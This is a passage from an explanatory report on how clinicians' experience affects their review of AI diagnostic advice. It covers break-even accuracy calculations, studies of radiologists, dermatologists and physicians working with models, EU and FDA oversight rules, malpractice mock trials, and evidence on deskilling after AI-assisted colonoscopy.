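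Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much it helped them either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on different X-rays, the link between them was no longer significant. Weaker radiologists had initially appeared to gain much more because luck on individual X-rays exaggerated the difference, as it probably did among the family doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' study. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were still generally more accurate with it.

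Martin (2026) partly disagrees in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. Martin used data from the same experiment, included all 227 radiologists, and scored each judgement as right or wrong. AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.052).

The link became clearer once Martin allowed for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.7 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.5 points more. More accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the two effects had partly cancelled out.

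Martin's result qualifies the earlier one but doesn't overturn it. Neither link was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists intended to match Yu and colleagues' sample, and the link with calibration weakened under some other measures. Martin also studied skill, whereas the earlier finding was about years of experience.

Years of experience could be a misleading measure when people's confidence needs to match their accuracy, because experience may increase confidence more than accuracy. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), years of experience explained 38% of the variation in radiologists' accuracy when they used a model, but 76% of the variation in their confidence.

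Experience with a particular AI system may be more useful than experience with AI tools in general. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they learned where their system often went wrong and checked those findings more carefully. Neither long clinical practice nor a course in machine learning would teach them this. However, this evidence is self-reported, and only one of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review followed how people's decisions with AI changed over time.

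### Why years can mislead

Doctors who have practised for longer do not reliably provide better care. *The relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge or quality of care. Performance fell with years in practice or age on at least some measures in 45 of them, and it rose on at least one measure without a later fall in only two.

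*Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), a review of later research, was more favourable to experience. Of the 63 evaluations it covered, 27 found at least a partly positive link between experience and quality of care, 22 found none and 14 found at least a partly negative one. The two reviews covered different periods and outcomes, and the earlier one included medical knowledge as an outcome, which may favour recent graduates. Both reviews also tally results, which is a weak way to combine studies.

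The 2021 review's positive findings were clearest for safety, particularly in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 17 studies of about 7.3 million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, while the limited evidence on non-surgical care favoured younger physicians. This pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need quick, clear feedback to improve, since surgeons often learn within days whether an operation went badly. But surgery also depends on manual skill, which isn't needed to review a model's advice.

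Doctors with different amounts of experience also trained at different times. Among doctors tested in 2026, those with 30 years' practice qualified around 1996 and those with five years' around 2021. If the older group does worse, we can't tell from a single comparison whether their skills have declined or they learned older methods. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow the same doctors over time or compare doctors at the same career stage in different decades.

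*Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making* reports that hospitalists (doctors who specialise in caring for hospital patients) had higher patient mortality in their first year than those with more than two years' experience. But it also reports that hospitalists under 40 had lower patient mortality than older ones. Experience may help a great deal at the start and then matter less than recent training.

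People who join AI experiments are not typical of their profession. Yu and colleagues recruited from companies that read scans remotely and from one health system in Vietnam. Senior doctors who volunteer may be unusually comfortable with technology, and the busiest ones may not volunteer. A study could therefore overstate or understate the value of experience, depending on who volunteers.

### How much is substantial?

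No study establishes how much experience a reviewer needs. To show a threshold, researchers would have to test people with a wide range of experience on both correct and incorrect advice, find a point where accuracy rises sharply or levels off, and then find the same point in a different group of people.

Most cut-offs simply divide a sample. Yu and colleagues split radiologists at six years because that was the median, while *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) split clinicians at 11. The choice of cut-off can hide a real effect. If skill rises for three years and then levels off, a split at six years puts many people who have already reached that level in the less experienced group, so the two groups will look similar. A single split can also miss an inverted U like the one Allen and Choudhury proposed.

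A skill threshold can be unreliable even when it is based on data. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without older software for detecting cancer. The researchers used the study's results to choose the cutoffs for reader skill and cancer difficulty. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher, but the six most skilled readers' rate for difficult cancers was 14.5 points lower. Because the top group had only six readers, we would need to see the same cutoffs produce a similar pattern among other readers before trusting them.

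The closest evidence for a threshold comes from research without AI. In *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen*, 263 trainee doctors in Japan answered questions about five written cases. Their scores rose quickly with the first 100 to 200 cases seen in training, then more slowly. But trainees who had seen more cases may have differed in other ways, and the study did not test whether they could recognise wrong advice.

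In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram trial, improvement seemed to come much later, in the group that averaged more than 15 years' experience. But wrong suggestions still misled that group too often for 15 years to be a safe threshold.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to an AI system on realistic cases before deciding whether to give them its help. Testing avoids guessing from years of experience or job titles, but a short test won't be precise. A reviewer who catches half of a system's errors in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 6 to 14 in a test with 20 wrong suggestions.

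## Does an experienced reviewer still improve decisions when the model is more accurate?

In the mammogram trial, even the very experienced radiologists were only about one percentage point more accurate than an AI that was right 70% of the time, so a slightly better model would have matched them.

### The break-even point

As before, a is the model's accuracy, and R and C are the reviewer's accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Always following the model is better when the errors a reviewer introduces, a × (1 − R), outnumber the errors they catch, (1 − a) × C. Solving for a, this happens when

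a > C / (C + 1 − R)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. It rises as reviewers correct more of the model's errors and falls as they reject more of its correct answers. For the very experienced radiologists, R was 0.823 and C was 0.455, which gives a break-even accuracy of 0.455 / 0.632, or about 72%.

| Radiologists | Break-even accuracy | Final accuracy, model right 70% of the time | Final accuracy, model right 95% of the time |
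|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 49% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 72% | 71% | 80% |

With the 95% model, every group would be far less accurate than the model alone. In 1,000 mammograms, a very experienced radiologist would correct about 23 of the model's 50 errors but replace about 168 of its 950 right answers with wrong ones. The accuracy gap between the most and least experienced groups would also shrink from about 10 percentage points to 4.

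These projections assume that R and C stay fixed as the model improves, which is unlikely. Radiologists who found that a system was nearly always right would probably accept more of its suggestions, which would raise R and lower C. A better model's remaining errors may also be on harder cases, which would lower C further. A reviewer who accepted every suggestion would be exactly as accurate as the model.

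Even a reviewer who adjusted perfectly could improve little on a very accurate model. Suppose their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice stays the same, but they reject advice only when their doubts are strong enough to outweigh the model's record. In a yes-or-no task, under standard signal detection assumptions, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 (about the same as the intensive care physicians) could raise accuracy from 80% to about 85%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer could reach only about 95.2%, because few of their doubts would be worth acting on.

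### People and models together

Experiments also suggest that how well a person and a model perform together depends on which is more accurate alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, while adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone.

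An AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with its help, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. On birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

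Part of the explanation may simply be that people who disagreed with the AI were much more likely to be right if they kept their own answer about birds than about hotel reviews. If people and the AI erred independently, the AI would be wrong in about 61% of disagreements about birds but only 31% of those about hotel reviews. But people who always kept their own answers about birds would have scored only 81%, so participants must also have recognised many of their own mistakes.

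Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, such as doctors and crowd workers. Results varied so much between experiments that this finding doesn't rule out a benefit from expertise, but it does suggest that professionals won't necessarily improve on the AI.

*Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) reviewed 44 articles, all about experts, but only ten reported the accuracy of the experts alone, the AI alone, and the two together. When the experts and the AI were both highly accurate and had similar accuracy, the two together could be more accurate than either alone. For example, six radiologists distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonia with 85% accuracy alone and 90% with an AI that was 87% accurate. When the experts were much less accurate than the AI, using it improved their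 decisions, but they remained less accurate than the AI alone.

In two other studies, experts did worse with the AI than alone, but the AI's advice was right only half the time. These results don't necessarily contradict the gain that Vaccaro and colleagues found when people were better than the AI, because experts can benefit from a model somewhat less accurate than they are but get little help from such inaccurate advice.

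One study in the review asked 36 retina specialists and 30 other ophthalmologists to judge 100 retinal scans. Both groups used the same AI, which was right 96.3% of the time. With its help, the specialists' accuracy rose from 91.8% to 95.2%, and the others' from 85.9% to 90.5%. The specialists were still almost five percentage points more accurate than the others, but neither group matched the AI. The specialists came much closer to the AI's accuracy than expected from the mammogram figures, so they must have accepted nearly all of its correct advice or reached the same answers themselves.

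### Radiologists who learned their own scores

People might stop overruling a more accurate model if they knew how their own accuracy compared with the model's. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) tested this with eight practising radiologists who looked for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first round, each radiologist judged 75 cases alone, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer.

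At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw their own accuracy from the first round, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy with the AI's help. They had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. They then judged 100 cases, half of them from the first round, with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

| | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 63.2% | Not measured |
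| Radiologists with AI | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (R) | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (C) | 35% | 32% |
| Break-even accuracy | 63.5% | 63.3% |

The last three rows are calculated from the study's counts. R and C barely changed, although the radiologists now knew their scores and the AI was more accurate on the new set of cases. The radiologists still overruled the AI in about 22 of 100 cases and were right in only 35% of those. In the first round, when they kept an answer that the AI contradicted, they were right 44% of the time.

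On the 50 cases that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists scored 65.7% with the AI before the feedback and 64.7% after it, while the AI scored 70.0%. Eight participants may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. The researchers also changed when radiologists saw the prediction at the same time as they introduced the feedback, so we can't separate the two effects. But there is no sign in the results that one summary of past performance is enough to make experts defer to a better model. Months of daily use might have a larger effect.

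A majority vote of the eight AI-assisted radiologists scored 73.3% in the first round, four points more than the AI. After the feedback, the vote scored 75.0%, one point less than the AI. Some individual radiologists' mistakes evidently cancelled out, but few hospitals could pay eight people to read each scan.

### Models and specialists in 2026

Experienced people are still more accurate than the best model on some tasks but not others. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, JAMA Dermatology, 2026), physicians with more than ten years' experience chose the right one of nine diagnostic categories 74.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the best model. Physicians with less than a year's dermoscopy experience scored 59.1%, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World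 Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

The same model was better than physicians overall at the simpler task of separating harmless lesions from malignant ones. It correctly identified 94% of the harmless lesions, while physicians identified 65%. But the most experienced dermatologists found the largest share of the cancers. A clinic could therefore rank the model and physicians differently depending on whether it wanted an exact diagnosis, fewer unnecessary biopsies or fewer missed cancers.

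Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DermFM-Zero*, found a similar ranking with a newer model. The model scored 71.7% on skin cancer images and dermatologists averaged 69.4%, but clinicians with more than ten years' experience scored 1.9 percentage points higher than the model. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the similar results are weaker evidence than they would be from separate teams.

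Yan and colleagues also gave 34 clinicians the model's help with harder cases:

| Clinicians | Right diagnosis alone | Right diagnosis with the model | Appropriate management alone | Appropriate management with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 45% | 59% | Not given here | 70% |
| Experts | 55% | 65% | 74% | Not given here |

With the model's help, non-experts diagnosed more accurately than unassisted experts. This is limited evidence against the claim that people without domain experience can't decide accurately, because the two groups' confidence intervals overlap widely (54% to 64% and 48% to 62%) and the assisted non-experts still chose appropriate management slightly less often. Experts with the model's help made the most accurate diagnoses.

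General-purpose chatbots did much worse than specialists on some specialised images. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, specialists in nail disease diagnosed 85.0% of cases correctly, while four chatbots averaged 25.0%. In *Publicly Available Large Language Models for Trichoscopy*, which used magnified images of hair and scalp, dermatologists scored 58.1% and chatbots 18.2%. These results apply only to the versions tested, and newer ones may do much better.

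Language models have done better with written records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in Science in which a model outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency department records. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model found the right diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%. The model's lead was greatest when the records contained the least information. The comparison used only text, so it excluded anything a doctor might learn by examining the patient.

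Unlike these comparisons, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an experienced doctor reviews a language model's answer. Its 70 physicians scored 75% on written cases with ordinary references and 82% to 85% with a model customised to compare its reasoning with theirs. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians using it. Years of experience made no significant difference to the physicians' scores.

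The shortfall was clearer in a larger trial, reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), in which 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Help from GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored lower than those of many AI systems alone, partly because physicians left out valuable recommendations from the model. The researchers calculate that adding those recommendations would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the AI did, but this assumes the physicians could have told which recommendations were valuable.

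### Less review, or review of different cases?

Some people conclude from such results that there should be less human review as models improve. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people make accurate systems' decisions worse because they want to contribute, underestimate the system and trust human judgement more. The meta-analysis and the prostate study are good evidence that review can lower average accuracy. But the article opposes removing people altogether, and suggests letting a system decide alone when its confidence is high and sending other cases to a person.

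Others think that experienced review remains worthwhile because average accuracy hides the cases where a model does badly. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the one case in ten that is unusual. If reviewers kept the same R and C as in the mammogram trial, the results would be:

| Review | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Very experienced radiologist reviews every case | 80.5% |
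| Very experienced radiologist reviews only unusual cases | 95.8% |
| Inexperienced radiologist reviews only unusual cases | 94.6% |

The model's 60% accuracy on unusual cases is below the experienced group's break-even point but above the inexperienced group's, so an experienced radiologist improves those decisions and an inexperienced one makes them worse. Experience can therefore still matter when the model is very accurate overall, if someone can identify which cases to review.

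Review that lowers average accuracy can also be worthwhile if some mistakes are much more harmful than others. With a 95% accurate model and the same R and C, a very experienced radiologist's review is worthwhile if the model errors it corrects are more than about seven times as harmful, on average, as the errors it introduces. For an inexperienced radiologist, they would have to be about 19 times as harmful. Ratios this high might be realistic if the reviewer mostly caught cancers the model had missed and the new errors mostly led to unnecessary tests, but not if the reviewer also dismissed many cancers that the model had found.

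The evidence on missed cancers is mixed. The most experienced dermatologists in Anriot and colleagues' study found more cancers than the models did. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that among skin cancer referrals at a British hospital, the AI found 95.3% of cancers and dermatologists found 88.5%. The AI also raised more false alarms, so dermatologists could help by clearing harmless lesions it flagged, but they might also clear some cancers.

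Wu and colleagues found that following AI recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. To catch an omission, a reviewer must know what the recommendation should include, and experience in the field could provide that knowledge. The trial didn't test whether more experienced physicians caught more omissions.

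Some evidence also suggests that models do badly when cases differ from their training data. When Anriot and colleagues gave their best model clinical photographs and patient details as well as magnified images, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 66.3%, and the most experienced physicians' lead grew from two percentage points to eight. According to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers attributed part of the fall to differences between these photographs and those used in training.

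Rare diseases are a weaker reason for review, because people find them difficult too. In *RareLens* (2026), an AI system for rare diseases successfully handled 21.3% of cases from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for physicians with its help and 0.8% for physicians without it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that unaided doctors were least reliable on rare diseases, though the five specialists in that comparison were junior. A doctor may see only a few cases of a rare disease in a career, so even long experience gives little practice. Review seems more promising for cases that are unfamiliar to the model but familiar to the reviewer, such as an ordinary lesion photographed with a new camera.

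Such cases are hard to identify in advance, but disagreement between the person and the AI can signal them. Berger and colleagues used their ten datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks any tie. The procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was more accurate when the second person was more skilled, so Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers.

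The procedure gains accuracy mainly by accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the AI's advice directly kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The tie-breaker might therefore suit an organisation that wants the highest average accuracy better than one that keeps experienced reviewers mainly to catch a model's rare but dangerous errors.

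## What do rules and workplaces require of reviewers, and can their experience be kept?

Rules in the European Union and the United States rely on people to catch a system's errors but don't specify how much experience those people need.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act sets some of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. In the European Commission's text of the Act, Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires providers to enable these people to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Neither article specifies whether competence means domain experience, ML knowledge or both.

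These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. According to an independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they will apply to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

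The same law weakened the AI literacy duty, which has applied to nearly every organisation using AI since February 2025. Employers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to support its development. Under the amended Article 4, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, they needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. One reason lawmakers gave for the change was the burden on smaller companies. In the Act, AI literacy means understanding AI well enough to use it in an informed way and know its risks, which is much less than ML knowledge.

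In the United States, a reviewer's ability to check a recommendation can determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. The Food and Drug Administration explains the test in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software for health professionals escapes device regulation if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
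2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check. The sepsis alert that Adam Hart received would probably fail for this reason.

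| Rule | Domain experience | ML knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Not named, though "competence" could include it | Not named, though "training" could include it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not named | Understanding of the particular system's limitations, and awareness of automation bias |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Employers must take it into account when they choose training | General AI literacy, at no set level |
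| FDA exemption | The user must be a health professional, with no set level of experience | Not required, though some of the recommended information is hard to use without it |

### Does the evidence support these requirements?

The evidence somewhat supports Article 26's requirement that reviewers have authority. Hart needed a physician to change the order, and Allegheny County's call workers may have followed mistaken flags to avoid asking a supervisor for approval.

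It is also sensible not to define competence as a number of years, because years of experience are a poor guide to skill. Employers then need another way to judge it. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief, cites a review which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public. The brief proposes that everyone who oversees a high-risk system, whatever their seniority, have their competence assessed at least once a year. But a written test of AI literacy would leave out most of what matters. To learn whether someone can review a system's advice, an employer has to give them cases with right and wrong advice and count how often they reject the right advice and accept the wrong advice.

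Some official advice is more specific than the law. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, suggests that overseeing a system that reads MRI scans may require expertise in radiology, and that overseeing one that scores mortgage applicants may require expertise in finance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes developers monitoring a system's technical performance while domain experts evaluate its outputs, which is close to the division of work that the experiments suggest. The AI Act allows organisations to divide the work this way but doesn't require it.

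The evidence for making reviewers aware of automation bias is weaker. People in the hiring research became more thorough when they knew about possible errors, but planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models.

The FDA's exemption excludes software that analyses images, so it mainly covers advice based on written information, where the evidence that experience helps is thinner than it is for mammograms. The background information the FDA recommends might help, but the studies of described cases didn't test software that came with all of it.

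Some of that information would be hard for someone without ML expertise to use. The FDA recommends describing the data behind the software so that professionals can assess whether the data represent their patients. A doctor who knows those patients may be able to judge this. The FDA also wants professionals to be able to assess whether the developers followed best practices, such as using independent datasets for development and validation, but a doctor with no ML knowledge may not know why the datasets should be independent. The FDA says developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but only "in some cases".

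The EU gives reviewers less legal weight. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. Experienced reviewers in both the mammogram and prostate studies missed more than half of the AI's errors, which supports this caution.

### The legal risk of overruling an AI

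Reviewers may also follow advice they doubt because they fear a lawsuit. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented case. An AI correctly flagged bleeding on a patient's brain scan, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result; in the other, the radiologist read it first without the result and then with it. About 75% of participants found a breach of duty after the single reading and 53% after the double reading.

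The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants were responding to the procedure rather than its accuracy. A hospital could therefore have a good legal reason to make radiologists judge each scan before they see the AI's answer, even though this did little to improve accuracy in the skin and eardrum trials.

People's answers about an invented case may not predict real verdicts. As AJMC (2026) notes, the study also can't show whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

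*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes related mock trials by Bernstein's team. When the AI had flagged a problem that the radiologist missed, participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in a brain bleed case and 78.7% in a lung cancer case. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, or when they learned the AI's error rate.

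The error rate matters because most of an AI's alarms can be false even when it is quite accurate. Suppose 5 in 100 scans show bleeding, and an AI flags 95% of those and 10% of the rest. It will flag about 14 of the 100 scans, and nine or ten of those will be false alarms. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged the scan may assume that the radiologist ignored near-certain evidence.

In all of these cases the radiologist had wrongly dismissed a problem. Correctly dismissing a false alarm helps the patient, but these decisions don't reach court because nobody sues over them. Radiologists may therefore be safest legally if they order another scan whenever the AI raises an alarm. Bernstein worries about such defensive medicine, which adds costs and anxiety.

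One of the main things experienced reviewers can do is clear harmless cases that an AI has flagged. If dermatologists followed every alarm to protect themselves, their experience would make no difference to those patients. A researcher who saw only the final decisions might mistake this self-protection for automation bias.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law mainly protected doctors who followed an AI's wrong advice, it would do little for those who overrule an AI, and agreeing with the AI might become even safer legally by comparison. Telling jurors the system's error rate more directly addresses the legal risk of overruling it.

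### Does using AI erode experience?

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors were experienced; each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

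The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study didn't randomise exposure to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload. Including those done with AI, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier or more tired doctors may find less. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

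The results with the AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than they had without it in the first period. That difference could be due to chance. But if the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, we would expect a useful AI to raise detection above the earlier rate, unless the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

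Three months is also a short time for someone to forget what they learned over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had grown used to the AI's prompts, and the study doesn't distinguish this from a loss of skill. Patients would be harmed either way, but a lapse in attention might be easier to reverse.

Research on older software gives mixed results. *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which accountants used software that automated their work on fixed assets, and their loss of skill became apparent only when they lost access to it. In another study, a system that supplied expert knowledge improved users' performance without preventing them from learning facts. These systems contained rules or instructions written by people, which may teach users more than a prediction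 alone does.

Bauer and colleagues therefore tested machine learning directly in an online experiment, where they paid participants to solve a series of logic puzzles and gave them constant feedback. One group had predictions from a machine learning system for the first half, then lost them without warning. The other group solved the same puzzles without help throughout. Once the system was gone, the first group turned out to have developed less skill. How far their performance dropped depended on how blindly they had trusted the predictions.

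The researchers chose an unfamiliar task so that nobody would start with any skill. The experiment is therefore about people who never learn to do a task, not experts who forget how. The participants were in a similar position to trainees who have an AI from the first day, although an online puzzle differs greatly from years of supervised medical training.

If trainees learn less with an AI, years of experience will become an even worse measure of skill. Most of the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram trial learned the job before today's AI systems existed. Someone who starts now and reads every mammogram with an AI could work for just as long but make fewer judgements alone, so they may not have the advantage that Dratsch and colleagues found.

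### Can some skills be given up?

Some doctors think the worry about losing skills is overdone. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once feared that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, surgeons learned to handle many of those complications without opening it.

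Those surgeons could do without the old skill because they could eventually treat complications of the new methods with the new methods themselves. Reviewing a model's advice is different when the reviewer's skill is needed to correct the model's mistakes. If a model is so accurate that reviewers no longer improve its decisions, losing their skill would usually do little harm, but in some situations an organisation would still need people who can do the task without the model.

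One is a sudden failure. TechDispatch gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots had to fly manually and failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots lacked adequate training for flying manually in those conditions.

Another is a change in the data, such as a new disease or a new scanner. Bauer and colleagues point out that an organisation may then have to stop using a model until it has enough new cases to retrain it. People must make the decisions in the meantime, and those decisions may supply the data for retraining. If nobody can still do the task well, the next model may learn from poor examples.

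Testing a model also takes people who can supply the right answers. Not every reviewer needs to keep every skill. A hospital might need only a few radiologists who regularly read scans unaided, as long as it knows who they are and can reach them when the system fails. But it would have to choose them before their skill faded, and few hospitals can predict exactly which skills they will need the next time the system fails. At the meeting where Chehade spoke, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills doctors need to retain.

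### What workplaces can do

TechDispatch recommends many ways to improve review, but most of them are proposals with little evidence from trials.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first takes time and doesn't reliably make them more accurate. It may be more useful as a record. An employer who later learns the right answers can use it to work out how accurate each person is without the system, how often they accept good corrections and how often they abandon right answers. These are hard to learn from final decisions alone. TechDispatch reports, for example, that in 95% of cases Spanish police followed a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. A first judgement would help to show whether they deferred to the system or had already reached the same view. Recording one would also make reviewers practise the task.

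With such records, an employer could assign cases by skill instead of job title. Reviewers who improve on the model could take the cases where it is least reliable, and the best of them could settle disagreements, as Berger and colleagues suggest. The records would have to be large, though. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who handles 1,000 cases a year will see only about ten errors, too few to show whether that reviewer is good at catching them.

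Planting 40 cases with wrong advice would provide more evidence by bringing the total to about 50 errors. Someone who catches half of all errors in the long run would then usually catch between 18 and 32 of them, which is still imprecise but enough to identify very weak reviewers. TechDispatch also suggests simulating anomalies, because people become less alert when a system rarely fails. It cites process control research in which experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias.

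However, the extra cases would raise the error rate that the reviewer sees from 1% to almost 5%. This might make reviewers more suspicious of all advice, so the employer would also have to count how often they rejected correct advice. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the model's own, so reviewers who catch them might still miss real ones. Someone would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient or a benefits claimant.

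A second reviewer is another safeguard. TechDispatch distinguishes a colleague who checks the first person's decision from one who judges the case without knowing that decision, and only the latter gives an independent opinion. The AI Act requires two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control. For other uses, an employer could reserve a second review for disagreements and high-stakes cases.

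Regular practice without the system may not be enough to preserve skill. In the colonoscopy study, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the AI after it arrived, but their detection rate in those fell. If the AI caused the fall, frequent unaided practice didn't prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors also learned what they had missed, for example by reviewing recordings afterwards. This would give them the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for real skill.
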